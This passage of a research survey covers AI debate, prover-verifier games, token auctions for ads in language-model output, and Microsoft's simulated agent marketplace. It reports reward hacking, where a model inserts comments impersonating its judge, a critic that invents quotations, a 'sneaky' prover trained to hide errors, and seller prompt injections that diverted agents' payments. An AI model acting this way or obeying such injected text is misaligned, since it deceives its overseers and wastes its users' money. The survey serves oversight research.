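where η shrinks as Bob computes more. A prover who is always wrong therefore earns almost nothing. It follows that Alice answers nearly every question correctly at an equilibrium in which she commits to a strategy first and Bob then replies as well as he can. This is a much more limited result than the one Irving and colleagues had hoped for in 2018, since it holds only for questions with stable arguments that Alice can support. If she has only a fragile argument, she loses even when she is right. The method rejects some true answers in order to keep false ones out.

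The guarantee may be hard to use in training. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, the honest prover's guaranteed payoff is 1/4⁶, or 1/4,096, while the payoff in a single debate can swing by up to one point in the last round. Bob's workload also includes a factor of q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. This factor is about 16,000 for four subclaims and more than 10 billion for ten. Alice can use fewer subclaims at a time, but the debate then needs more levels, which shrinks the guaranteed payoff further.

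The definition of stability caused an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of the paper. The three university researchers found and corrected the error.

Theorists are still changing the rules of debate. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) builds on the prover-estimator protocol, and *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) replaces the two debaters with a single prover. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that the theory should centre on learning, since a winning strategy for the honest side is no use if the debaters never learn it in training.

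### Tests with weak judges

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate without training the debaters for it. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides of two-answer questions from nine sets. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models. All the researchers worked at Google DeepMind, including János Kramár, the first author of the lab's study of contracts in Diplomacy.

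They compared debate with having the judge answer alone and with consultancy, in which a single adviser argued for an answer that was wrong half the time.

| Questions | Debate against consultancy | Debate against the judge alone |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, where only the debaters see the article | Better | Better, except with the weakest judge |
| Maths, logic, science and general knowledge | Better | Slightly better with GPT-3.5, no clear difference with Gemini Pro 1.0, worse with the weakest and strongest judges |
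| Questions with images | Better | No clear difference |

Kenton and colleagues acknowledged that it isn't hard to beat an adviser who is wrong half the time. On the reading questions, judges did best when they could read the article themselves. Longer debates didn't help. The team examined 12 logic questions that the strongest judge got wrong and found that the judge's own faulty reasoning caused 11 of the failures. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw correctly.

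Debate looked better when the adviser, or one of the debaters, could choose which answer to defend. The model chose correctly on 88 percent of the reading questions, 84 percent of the second group and 71 percent of the image questions. When it chose wrongly, judges were much more likely to notice in a debate than with a lone adviser, though they also rejected correct choices slightly more often. This would be a good trade in training, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

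The judge's skill matters as much as the debaters'. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual puzzles. Two of the researchers worked at Palaestra Research and the third was independent. Adding a critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points for three pairs and made no difference for the other two. It helped where the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of argument did not help. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but developers could check for both conditions before they rely on debate.

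People may be better judges of debates than weaker language models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges became more accurate after debates, while the effect on weaker language models ranged from significant gains to losses. Experiments that use a weaker model instead of a person may therefore underestimate how well debate works.

### OpenAI's prover-verifier games

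OpenAI studied a related game in which the judge sees one solution at a time. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) wanted a model to write solutions that people could check. Their team was part of OpenAI's Superalignment group, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people.

The researchers used school maths problems with known answers and two models from the GPT-4 family. The larger model, the prover, wrote solutions in one of two roles. In the "helpful" role it earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the smaller model, the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for convincing solutions with wrong answers. Each round, the researchers trained the verifier on solutions from earlier rounds to tell correct ones from incorrect ones, then trained the prover against it. In the main experiments, the verifier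 had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power.

They then gave people 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct.

| Prover | Accuracy on maths | How well people could check its solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Lowest | Well |
| Trained only to get the right answer | Highest | Much less well |
| Trained against the verifier | In between | About as well as before training |

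The prover trained only for correct answers began solving each problem several ways at once, and its writing eventually became largely unintelligible. Kirchner and colleagues used the term "legibility tax" for the accuracy lost by making solutions readable. They suggested that a model might avoid this loss by reasoning in any form and then writing a separate, readable proof.

The researchers trained the prover to satisfy a small model, but people also found its work easier to check, so the gain in readability helps oversight. However, people also found the sneaky prover's errors harder to spot in later rounds, although that part of the study was a pilot with design flaws. The method therefore produces a model that is good at hiding mistakes, which is useful for training critics but would have to be kept away from users. The method also needs known answers, so it can't yet be used where people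 can't check the work at all.

### Training models to debate

DeepMind has since trained models on debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied training in which a weaker AI judge supplies the rewards. A model trained this way often learns to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. All the researchers did the work at Google DeepMind, and one of them, Harri Edwards, had also worked on the prover-verifier games at OpenAI.

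A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played two roles, each with its own prompt. As Alice it solved hard maths problems, and as Bob it criticised Alice's solutions. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes for Alice's answer and Bob's was the remaining share, so six votes out of eight gave Alice 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

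Without Bob, Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. By the time training was 60 percent complete, nearly all her solutions contained such comments. Her rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell from a peak of 72.6 percent. With Bob, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between that result and Alice's peak without Bob.

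The lasting accuracy matters more than the two extra points, because developers who don't know the true answers can't tell when to stop training. But some of that lasting accuracy may come from slower training, because the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and spent about half of each batch on Bob. A single-player run slowed by the same amount would show how much.

Training did not make Bob honest, because he received more reward for attacking correct solutions than for confirming them. By late in training he rarely conceded, even though one version of his prompt told him to confirm correct solutions. He pointed out real gaps but also quibbled over wording. With a weaker judge, he invented quotations and claimed that Alice had misread the problem. In early runs without a word limit, he won almost every debate by writing at length, so the team capped his replies at between 50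 and 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will learn to fool the judge unless the rules restrict them. They also describe a similar experiment by another team, in which accuracy rose while the critic increasingly misled the judge.

The hope in the 2018 proposal was that both debaters would be honest, but in this experiment only Alice's answers improved. That could be enough if a company used only her answers, but Alice and Bob share one network, so the same training also teaches the model to make misleading objections. The researchers have not yet tested whether this behavior spreads to other tasks. They also want to try debate on questions without clear answers, where oversight is most needed and a persuasive falsehood may be harder to detect.

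### Whether companies use debate

Debate has been safety research from the start, unlike most of the equilibrium work at DeepMind and Meta. But none of these papers documents a released model trained with debate, or a company that uses debate to oversee its own systems. DeepMind's 2026 experiment comes closest, but it was a research run. DeepMind's 2025 safety plan lists debate among its proposed methods. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that developers mainly use self-play to generate training data for weaker models, rather than as a live alignment method.

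Much of the work has moved outside the companies along with Geoffrey Irving. He led teams at OpenAI and then DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, according to LawZero's page *Geoffrey Irving*. By the time of his 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he had co-founded Resolution, a new organisation for research on aligning superintelligence. Australia's government has also funded research on debate, including *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026).

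*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which Irving co-wrote, outlines how a developer might one day use debate training to argue that a system is safe. According to Elasky and colleagues, the case requires debate to supply a reward signal that developers can trust. It also assumes that training converges, that the model explores enough strategies during training, and that obfuscated arguments can be kept under control.

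## Google Research: auctions over language model output

Google Research has studied auctions in which advertisers bid to influence the text that a language model writes. The idea comes from the company's long experience with advertising auctions, which its market algorithms team studies.

### The team's record in advertising

Real advertisers have budgets, take part in millions of auctions and often let software bid for them, none of which fits the textbook auction of a single item. Google Research lists the team's work on each of these. A 2019 paper proves that when every advertiser uses the best available bidding software, the bidding programs reach an equilibrium, and advertisers together get at least half the value that a central planner could have given them.

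Another 2019 paper studies opponents who learn by keeping their regret low. It shows that a player who knows an opponent uses a certain common learning method can sometimes earn more than by announcing a strategy and letting the opponent respond. Low regret therefore doesn't protect a learning program from exploitation.

### One bid, one word at a time

*Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023) proposes auctions that sell influence over the content instead of space beside it. All five researchers worked at Google Research, Haifeng Xu as a visitor from the University of Chicago. The paper won the best paper award at the 2024 ACM Web Conference.

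A normal auction would give the whole advertising space to the highest bidder. But a language model can also write one ad for two companies, such as an airline that flies to Hawaii and a resort there. The token auction does this one token (a word or part of a word) at a time:

1. Each advertiser supplies a language model and a single bid.
2. Every model reads the text so far and gives each possible next token a probability.
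3. The auction merges these probabilities, giving more weight to higher bids.
4. The program draws a token from the merged probabilities, adds it to the text and charges the advertisers.
5. It repeats this until it draws a token that ends the text.

Economists usually ask bidders how much they value each possible outcome. In *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models (Extended Abstract)*, Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues called this unrealistic for auctions over language model output, because an advertiser would have to put a price on every possible set of probabilities. An advertiser's language model gives only the set the advertiser most prefers.

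The auctioneer therefore has little information about what an advertiser prefers. Suppose an advertiser's model gives two words probabilities of 60 and 40 percent. The advertiser might prefer either 50–50 or 80–20, since 80–20 is further from its own probabilities but favours the word it likes better. It would surely prefer 70–30 to 80–20, because both deviate in the same direction and 70–30 is closer. The theory of payments uses only comparisons of this second kind, where one result is at least as close to the advertiser's probabilities on every word and deviates in the same direction as the other.

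### Two requirements

Dütting and colleagues set two requirements for a reasonable auction:

- **Payment monotonicity:** an advertiser pays more for one bid than for another exactly when it gets a better result.
- **Consistent aggregation:** if one bid gets an advertiser a better result than another bid does, it never gets a worse one when rivals change their bids.

They proved that any auction with both properties is equivalent to one with a monotone merging rule, meaning that a higher bid never gives an advertiser a worse result. Payments are numbers, so an advertiser can always rank them, and under the first property, ranking the payments also ranks the results. The advertiser can therefore order its possible bids from the worst result to the best. Under the second property, this order stays the same whatever the rivals do, so the designer can relabel the bids so that bigger numbers always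 give better results.

For example, an auction can satisfy both requirements even if it gives an advertiser more influence for a bid of $1 than for a bid of $2, and charges more for it. Swapping the influence and price attached to the two bids makes the auction monotone without changing what anyone can buy. A designer can therefore consider only monotone rules without losing anything.

### Merging two models

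The paper proposes two merging rules. Let pᵢ(t) be the probability that advertiser i's model gives token t, bᵢ the advertiser's bid and B the sum of all the bids. The linear rule takes an average weighted by the bids:

q(t) = Σ bᵢ pᵢ(t) / B

The log-linear rule averages the logarithms instead, which amounts to multiplying powers of the probabilities:

q(t) = (1/Z) × Π pᵢ(t)^(bᵢ/B)

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each rule imitates a stage of training. The linear rule gives what a model would learn from all the advertisers' texts together, weighted by their bids. The log-linear rule gives the result of preference training on a weighted average of their reward scores.

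Suppose Alpha Airlines bids $3 and Beta Resort bids $1, and the next word can be "Alpha", "Beta" or "Hawaii".

| Next word | Alpha's model | Beta's model | Linear rule | Log-linear rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Alpha" | 70% | 10% | 55% | 54% |
| "Beta" | 10% | 70% | 25% | 21% |
| "Hawaii" | 20% | 20% | 20% | 25% |

For "Alpha", the linear rule gives ¾ × 0.7 + ¼ × 0.1 = 0.55. The log-linear rule gives 0.7^¾ × 0.1^¼ = 0.43, and dividing by Z = 0.79 makes it 0.54.

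The log-linear rule favours words that every model gives a reasonable probability, so "Hawaii" gets 25 percent although both advertisers wanted 20. This is why the rule isn't monotone. If Alpha bids nothing, "Hawaii" gets the 20 percent that Alpha wants, but if Alpha raises its bid to $1, "Hawaii" rises to 27 percent. Under the linear rule, a higher bid never moves the result further from what the bidder wants. The linear rule also takes little compute to run, since the program can pick one advertiser at random, in proportion to the bids, and draw the word from that advertiser's model alone. Calculating the payments still requires all the models.

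### A second price without stated values

In a second-price auction for one item, the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. Dütting and colleagues found an equivalent payment rule for tokens by separating the bid from the randomness in sampling the token.

Keep Beta's bid at $1 and use the linear rule. If Alpha bids b, the word "Alpha" has a probability of (0.7b + 0.1)/(b + 1). The program draws a random number r between 0 and 1. It prints "Alpha" if r is below that probability, "Hawaii" if r is above 0.8, and "Beta" otherwise. Once r is fixed, raising Alpha's bid can change the word at most once, from "Beta" to "Alpha", and Alpha pays the bid at which the change happens. With a bid of $3:

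- If r is 0.05, the word is "Alpha" even for a bid of zero, so Alpha pays nothing.
- If r is 0.5, the word changes at a bid of $2, so Alpha gets its word and pays $2.
- If r is 0.6, the word would change only at $5, so the program prints "Beta" and Alpha pays nothing.

If changing "Beta" to "Alpha" is worth $3 to the airline, its best bid is $3 for every r, as in an ordinary second-price auction. The program calculates the threshold from the models and the bids, so it does not need the value of the change as a separate input.

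The average payment depends on how far the bid moves the merged probabilities towards the ones the advertiser wants. Let D(b) be the sum, over all tokens, of the gaps between the two. The average payment is then

½ ∫₀ᵇ [D(x) − D(b)] dx

which comes to about 38 cents in the example. The 2023 paper printed the two terms in the wrong order, which would have Google paying Alpha 38 cents. Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini*, corrected the mistake. Song Zuo, one of the token auction's inventors, and David Woodruff had asked a Gemini model to extend the theory from bids that are fractions to bids of any size. The model wrote the proofs, with human suggestions and some corrections.

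The extended version of the equivalence theorem requires that an advertiser never be indifferent between two different sets of probabilities. Woodruff and colleagues point out that preferences based on KL divergence violate this condition. Both merging rules are derived from KL divergence, so the theorem and the rules do not yet fully fit into a single theory.

### Exaggeration

The theory also assumes that advertisers may choose their bids strategically but supply honest models. In the example, Alpha would do better with an exaggerated model. If its model gave "Alpha" 80 percent, "Beta" 0 and "Hawaii" 20, the same $3 bid would produce merged probabilities of 62.5, 17.5 and 20 percent. These are closer to what Alpha really wants, and it would pay an average of 45 cents. With an honest model, Alpha would have to bid $7 to get the same probabilities, and would pay 72 cents.

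Dütting and colleagues thought such manipulation implausible in practice, because nobody understands a language model well enough to steer a whole text by distorting single tokens. This is a fair point about fine adjustments, but an advertiser might get much of the benefit by asking its model for a pushier ad, which requires no understanding of the model.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Advertising*, designed an auction that deals with this problem. They worked in China and at Stanford, not at Google. Advertisers report how much each possible next token is worth to them, and the payments make honest reporting their best strategy at every point in the text. Only one advertiser wins the ad, and an advertiser's chance of winning rises as the text comes to resemble the version it would have chosen. In simulations on real search queries, the auction produced more revenue than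 the tested alternatives and kept answer quality high.

### The demonstration

Dütting and colleagues tried both merging rules on a modified version of Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. They used one model with two prompts, one asking for an ad for a flight with Alpha Airlines and the other for a holiday at Beta Resort.

| Alpha's share of the total bids | Linear rule mentions | Log-linear rule mentions |
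|---|---|---|
| 100% | Alpha | Alpha |
| 55–75% | Both | Alpha |
| 45–50% | Both | Both |
| 40% | Both | Beta |
| 0–25% | Beta | Beta |

The ads changed with the bids as intended. However, the paper prints one ad for each setting and includes no reader ratings, so the results show only that the method can produce readable text.

Some of the ads also contain false claims. One offers a week at the resort "for just $1000" and others promise 20 percent off, although neither prompt mentioned a price or a discount. When the team replaced the airline with a competing hotel, the linear rule produced a "Gamma Resort" and a "Beta Hotel", mixing up the names of Gamma Hotel and Beta Resort. Dütting and colleagues expected further training to fix this mistake. The auction has no rule against false claims, since it measures only how close the text is to what the advertisers' models would write.

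### Later designs keep the ads separate

Google's researchers have since studied auctions that interfere less with the writing. In *Auctions with LLM Summaries* (2024), the auction sets how prominent each ad should be, and a language model then writes a summary to match.

In *Position Auctions in AI-Generated Content*, Balseiro, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2025) placed separate ads at points within a generated answer. All ten worked at Google Research, one of them also at Columbia University. An ad for dog food may get more clicks after a sentence about nutrition than after one about vets, so the auction needs a separate click estimate for each ad in each position.

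An ad can also reduce clicks on the others. Suppose two ads would each attract 20 percent of readers if shown alone. If readers compare both before choosing, each gets about 17 percent. If they read from the top and stop at the first ad they like, the top ad gets 20 percent and the second gets 16. Balseiro and colleagues found an efficient way to run the best possible auction when readers compare the ads, but only an approximation when they read from the top.

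In *Sponsored Questions and How to Auction Them*, Bhawalkar, Psomas and Wang (2025) considered selling the follow-up questions that a chatbot suggests. Psomas was at both Purdue University and Google Research. In their example, a user asks about running shoes, and four kinds of runner are equally likely: beginners and experts, on trails and on roads. One advertiser sells trail shoes and the other sells road shoes. Without more information, the best ad is worth an average of $15 to its advertiser. If the chatbot first suggests "I am looking for trail running shoes", the user's response shows which ad to use, and the average rises to $24.

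Bhawalkar and colleagues proved that a single auction for both the suggestion and the ad gives advertisers a reason to bid honestly. Selling the two separately is simpler but can waste almost all the possible value. In a footnote, they wrote that letting advertisers steer a conversation requires "utmost care" and that they were making no claims about their employers' plans.

Google's products have so far kept ads and answers apart. Sood (2026) reported in *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* that the company was bringing labelled ads to its AI search in ten more countries, and in the United States would also show them when people ask follow-up questions. Adam (2026) explained in *How To Advertise In Google AI Mode For Ecommerce* that Google builds shopping ads in AI Mode from merchants' product data. Duetting and Zuo (2025) presented the token auction on Google's research blog in *Mechanism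 design for large language models*, and added that their examples were not an announcement of any change to Google Ads.

Google has a reason to look for better ways to sell ads in AI answers. It cited weaker earnings from AI Mode as one cause of slower growth in search revenue, according to *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth* (Southern, 2026).

### Could the same mathematics serve users?

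A token auction is a way to combine people's conflicting wishes into one text. Dütting and colleagues noted that this resembles preference training, which also tries to fit a model to a group. But they wrote that preference training assumes people report their preferences honestly, while an auction has to allow for people who don't. Allowing for dishonesty could be useful in AI safety if groups tried to manipulate a model with false feedback.

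*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) presents an alternative to the token auction that uses no bids or payments. Like the auction, the method builds a text token by token from many people's preferences, but it draws on voting theory and is meant to produce a statement that is fair to all of them.

The linear rule would have another problem even if all bids were equal. It effectively picks an author separately for each token, which works for an airline and a resort that are happy to share an ad. When the advertisers were two rival hotels, however, the output advertised a third, invented hotel. People who disagree about abortion or taxes are more like the rival hotels, and a mixture of their sentences might express a view that none of them holds.

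In the auctions Google's researchers designed, bidders pay for influence over the model's output, and readers don't bid. Balseiro and colleagues define welfare as the platform's revenue plus the advertisers' gains, so a misleading ad that attracted more clicks would count as increasing welfare. Readers' interests matter only indirectly, because readers may stop clicking or leave.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues do more for the reader by including a KL penalty for moving away from the answer the model would have written without sponsors. But an advertiser with enough at stake can still change what the reader sees. If the penalty's strength is 1 and a word is worth 2 more to an advertiser than the alternative, the odds of that word over the alternative rise by a factor of e², or about seven.

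None of these papers states safety as its aim or documents a safety team that has used a token auction. The closest connection to safety is funding. Two researchers behind *Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models* (2026), Jiayuan Liu and Vincent Conitzer, thank the Cooperative AI Foundation and a fund belonging to Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to AI safety research, for their support. This funding does not show that anyone has used the auctions to make an AI system safer.

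## Microsoft Research: markets run by AI agents

In Google's token auctions, advertisers pay to influence what a language model writes. Economists at Microsoft have studied markets where language models themselves buy or sell.

### The economists and their subject

Microsoft Research has two economics groups, in New England and New York, and Nicole Immorlica, David Rothschild and Alex Slivkins have appeared on both staff lists. In September 2026, Microsoft Research also listed Brendan Lucier, Markus Mobius, Sonia Jaffe, Eleanor Dillon, Jake Hofman and Dan Goldstein in New England.

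Microsoft Research says its New York group exists because teams designing online services increasingly need both economics and computer science. Economics helps predict what self-interested users will do under a set of rules, and computer science shows which rules a computer can apply in a reasonable time. The groups' older subjects, such as auctions and prediction markets (where people bet on future events), mostly concern human participants. Since 2024, several members have asked what changes when an AI agent takes part on someone else's behalf.

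The economists were still working on this in November 2026, when they revised a paper. It lists Microsoft Research as the only affiliation for six of its eight authors. Immorlica was also at Yale, and Jaffe had moved to Microsoft's AI for Good lab.

### An adviser with aims of its own

*Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) proposed modelling AI as a player in the game, whereas economists had usually modelled it as a tool that lowers a cost or supplies information. A language model may have information that its user lacks, and its training leads it to behave as if it had preferences, which may differ from the user's.

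Their model adds an AI adviser for each player:

1. Chance settles the facts, ω. Each user and each adviser learns some of them.
2. The user and the adviser exchange messages. The conversation, τ, costs the user c(τ) in time or money.
3. The users choose their actions, a.
4. Each user gets u(a, ω) − c(τ), and each adviser gets v(τ, ω).

The adviser's payoff doesn't depend on a, because a deployed model usually sees only the conversation and never learns how things turned out.

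Even an adviser that tries to be accurate can change the result in an unexpected way. Suppose a user must write an email in one of two styles, each equally likely to be right. The right style is worth 5 and the wrong one −10. Thinking carefully costs 4 and always reveals the right style, while asking the AI costs 1 and gives the right answer 90 percent of the time. The user's average payoffs are:

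- Guessing: ½ × 5 − ½ × 10 = −2.5
- Thinking carefully: 5 − 4 = 1
- Asking the AI: 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 2.5

The user's best choice is to ask the AI, but one email in ten is then in the wrong style. Without the AI, the user would have thought carefully and got every email right.

Other problems arise when the adviser's aims differ from the user's. Developers often reward a model for answers that seem helpful at the time. A model trained this way might recommend a phone by stressing its surprisingly good camera and leaving out its ordinary faults. Immorlica and colleagues constructed a case in which every statement the adviser makes is true, but a rational user still gains nothing from the advice.

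Users may also misstate what they want. In a second example, the user describes some preferences, and the AI scores each available option by how well it fits them, minus a penalty set by the developer, then picks the option with the highest score. Suppose the penalty discourages harsh language, and a user wants a firm letter of complaint. An honest request might produce a mild letter, so the user asks for a harsh one and hopes the penalty will soften it to firm. This works if the user knows what the model can write, but otherwise the letter may come out harsh.

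### Open markets or walled gardens

In these models, people had advisers but made the decisions themselves. Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues (2025) considered markets where customers and businesses both delegate to agents in *The Agentic Economy*. All ten authors were at Microsoft Research, and all were on the New England list in September 2026.

They argued that the main benefit would be easier communication. For example, someone may stay with a bad tax preparer to avoid explaining their finances to a new one, but an agent could do the explaining. For this to work, agents must be able to talk without a fixed script, and the companies that run them must let them talk to one another.

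Agent markets could become "walled gardens", like today's app stores, where a company decides which agents may take part. The company could remove fraudulent agents and insure customers against mistakes, but it could also charge high fees and make it hard to leave. The alternative is an open "web of agents", where any agent can deal with any other. That would increase competition but require shared standards and new ways to establish trust.

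AI assistants might also change advertising. An assistant can consult far more businesses than a person has time for, so buying a customer's attention would become less useful and reliable feedback on products more valuable. Rothschild and colleagues still expected paid rankings wherever one company controls how agents find each other.

In Microsoft's *Opening digital markets so AI can shop — and negotiate — for you*, Rothschild acknowledged that tightly constrained agents offer some safety and control, but said it was "worth it to fight for the more open future". The case for openness is economic and includes no estimate of how much fraud an open market would add. The piece also names Microsoft's Copilot among the assistants that could become walled gardens, so the argument isn't simply a defence of the company's interests.

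### How Magentic Marketplace works

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated such a market to see how agents behave in it, and released the code. Eight of the 24 team members were from the New England list. Hofman, Lucier and Mobius were core contributors, Rothschild, Slivkins, Goldstein and Immorlica were contributors, and Matthew Vogel was a programme manager. Gagan Bansal, the first author, was from AI Frontiers, a Microsoft lab that builds agents. Everyone on the team was at Microsoft except one adviser, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University.

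The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors, all invented. A language model acts for each of them. A customer wants one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. A purchase goes as follows:

1. The customer's agent searches a directory, which shows names and descriptions but not full details.
2. It messages some of the businesses to ask about prices and extras.
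3. Their agents reply and may send a formal offer.
4. The customer's agent pays for an offer it accepts.

The customer's gain is

U = V × F − P

where V is the value of having the need met, P is the price, and F is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for and 0 otherwise. The team set V at twice the average price of the items. If they cost $20 on average, V is $40. A customer who gets everything for $18 gains $22, but one who pays $18 at a restaurant without the outdoor seating they asked for loses $18. Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains and losses.

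The agents know exactly what their customers want and are instructed to get it as cheaply as possible. Any loss therefore comes from an agent's mistakes, not from a conflict of interest with its customer. The simulation leaves out the misaligned advisers that Immorlica and colleagues had worried about.

### More choice, worse purchases

The team tested nine models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and three smaller models with downloadable weights. When agents started with the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and several others came close to the highest possible welfare. With an ordinary word search, the leading models still did better than they would have by buying from the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes, because they asked about the extras. Qwen3-14b, one of the smaller models, often stopped before paying or bought from several businesses without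 comparing them.

The researchers then varied the number of search results from 3 to 100. The table gives approximate welfare, taken from the charts and text of Microsoft's blog post about the experiment, *Magentic Marketplace*. The maximum welfare was about 2,200.

| Model | 3 results | 100 results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,000 | 1,100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,850 | 1,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,800 | 600 |
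| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,700 | 1,350 |
| GPT-4o | 1,550 | 1,450 |

(The blog's text puts GPT-5's final score at 1,400, but its chart and the 44 percent fall reported in the paper both suggest about 1,100. The team ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so the test understates what it could do.)

Agents did worse when they saw more search results, although an agent that read the first three and skipped the rest should have lost very little. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw, and Claude Sonnet 4 often contacted ones that didn't sell what the customer wanted. Gemini contacted them all and still did worse. Bansal and colleagues suspected that long conversations with unsuitable businesses confused the agents, and that more of the early offers were bad.

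### The first offer usually wins

Early offers matter because agents rarely waited for a second one. In a test with three competing offers, GPT-4o accepted the first every time in some settings, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 93 percent of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 87 percent. GPT-4.1 took the first offer least often, but among contractors it still chose the first 60 percent of the time and the third 13 percent.

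Bansal and colleagues described this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed over quality. The exact size is doubtful because every published rate is a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 purchases per model in each market. The test also measured only the order of acceptance, so it can't show how much better a late offer must be to win. But an agent that never looks at the second offer can't know whether it is better, so businesses selling to such agents have good reason to spend on faster replies instead of lower prices.

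The order of the search results mattered less. The leading models chose about equally among three identical businesses, while the small model Qwen3-4b chose the last one listed 57 percent of the time for restaurants and 67 percent for contractors.

Later experiments with other tasks found that listing order had stronger effects. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), language models chose between software tools with identical descriptions, and the first tool's share was about 72 percentage points higher, although Claude favoured the second. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), which measures how much extra an AI shopper will pay because of a marketing phrase, also found a strong preference for the first option. *PriceBench* (2026) requires agents to pass a test for order effects before it measures their preferences.

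### Fake awards and fake instructions

The team also let businesses put dishonest text in their descriptions. Some claimed false awards or made up reviews, and others warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Businesses also used prompt injection, which is text disguised as instructions to the model. One version announced an emergency and told agents not to contact the competitors.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost every manipulation attempt. Gemini was vulnerable mainly to the emergency message. Prompt injection often led GPT-4o and two of the smaller models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b, to send every payment to the dishonest business. Fake awards and reviews also worked on those two smaller models. The paper counts GPT-4.1 among the resistant models, although a caption in the blog post describes it as significantly more vulnerable than Gemini.

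The simulated attackers used a fixed set of texts and couldn't adjust them after a failure, so a real attacker would have more chances to succeed. But the tested models are from 2024 and 2025, and their successors may resist the same texts. A developer would need to repeat the test with new models and with attackers who learn from failed attempts.

### How a market can lose a good business

No agent in Magentic Marketplace learns from earlier customers. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of learning mathematically, using almost the same formula for a customer's gain as Magentic Marketplace.

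In their model, customers arrive one at a time and can pay to check whether a business suits them. Suppose a customer would value a suitable caterer at V = $100. The caterer charges P = $40, and one check before booking costs c = $2. Let p be the estimated chance that the caterer passes the check, and q the chance that a caterer who passes will turn out to be suitable. The caterer's score is

Vq − P − c/p

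With p = 0.5 and q = 0.8, this is 80 − 40 − 4 = $36. The customer's best plan is to check businesses in order of their scores, skip any whose score isn't positive, and buy from the first that passes.

If a run of bad luck lowers the estimate of p to 0.05, the score becomes 80 − 40 − 40 = 0. If no customer values the meal at more than $100, nobody checks that caterer again, so nobody discovers that the estimate is wrong.

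Lucier and colleagues proved that cheaper checks improve long-run learning and leave consumers better off. AI agents might also make checks more thorough, for example by asking about a guest's allergy before booking. That can backfire if the platform records only whether a caterer passed or failed overall, because later customers can't tell an unsuitable menu from a date that was already taken. When one fee covers all the checks, thorough checking helps in the long run if the platform records each result separately. But if businesses can also change their prices, thorough checking may weaken competition enough to leave consumers worse off.

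### Safety and the effect on products

Changes to the market's rules might address several of these failures. A platform could hold offers until a deadline and then show them together, which would remove the reward for replying first. *Advertising to Agents* recommends random ordering and hiding sellers' promotional text from the agent when it chooses. In its experiments, a warning in the prompt helped only one model out of five, which is a reason to prefer such rules to warnings.

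Manipulation is a more direct safety problem, because an agent that can make payments can also lose its owner's money. Bansal and colleagues recommended that people keep control of high-stakes purchases. In a talk about *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal said developers should understand agents' biases "before deployment and not after". The simulator can help developers find those biases, but a dishonest seller could use the same free software to learn which sales pitches work on which models.

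Neither the paper nor Microsoft's accounts of it mention a product that changed because of the results. Microsoft lists *Magentic Marketplace* as an "experiment" in Azure AI Foundry Labs, a showcase for research software.

The engineers now work in a different part of the company from the economists who helped to design the market. In early September 2026, AI Frontiers moved from Microsoft Research to Microsoft AI, the division that develops the company's models. John Langford, who helped found the lab, left the company. In *The End of AI Frontiers* (2026), he wrote that the new leadership favoured scaling over research and that the lab's other founding leaders had reached a similar conclusion. According to EconoTimes' *John Langford Says Microsoft AI Reorganization Clashed With His Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft said on its own page that the lab would continue its research on agents.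 The move puts that research closer to Microsoft's products.

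## From poker to reasoning models at OpenAI

OpenAI has put thousands of agents to work on one problem at a time, mostly in mathematics, whereas the agents in Microsoft's simulated market each work for a different customer or business. Noam Brown, the former Meta researcher who announced OpenAI's multi-agent team, previously worked on poker programs and found that they played much better when they spent time thinking before they acted.

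### Solving a hand while playing it

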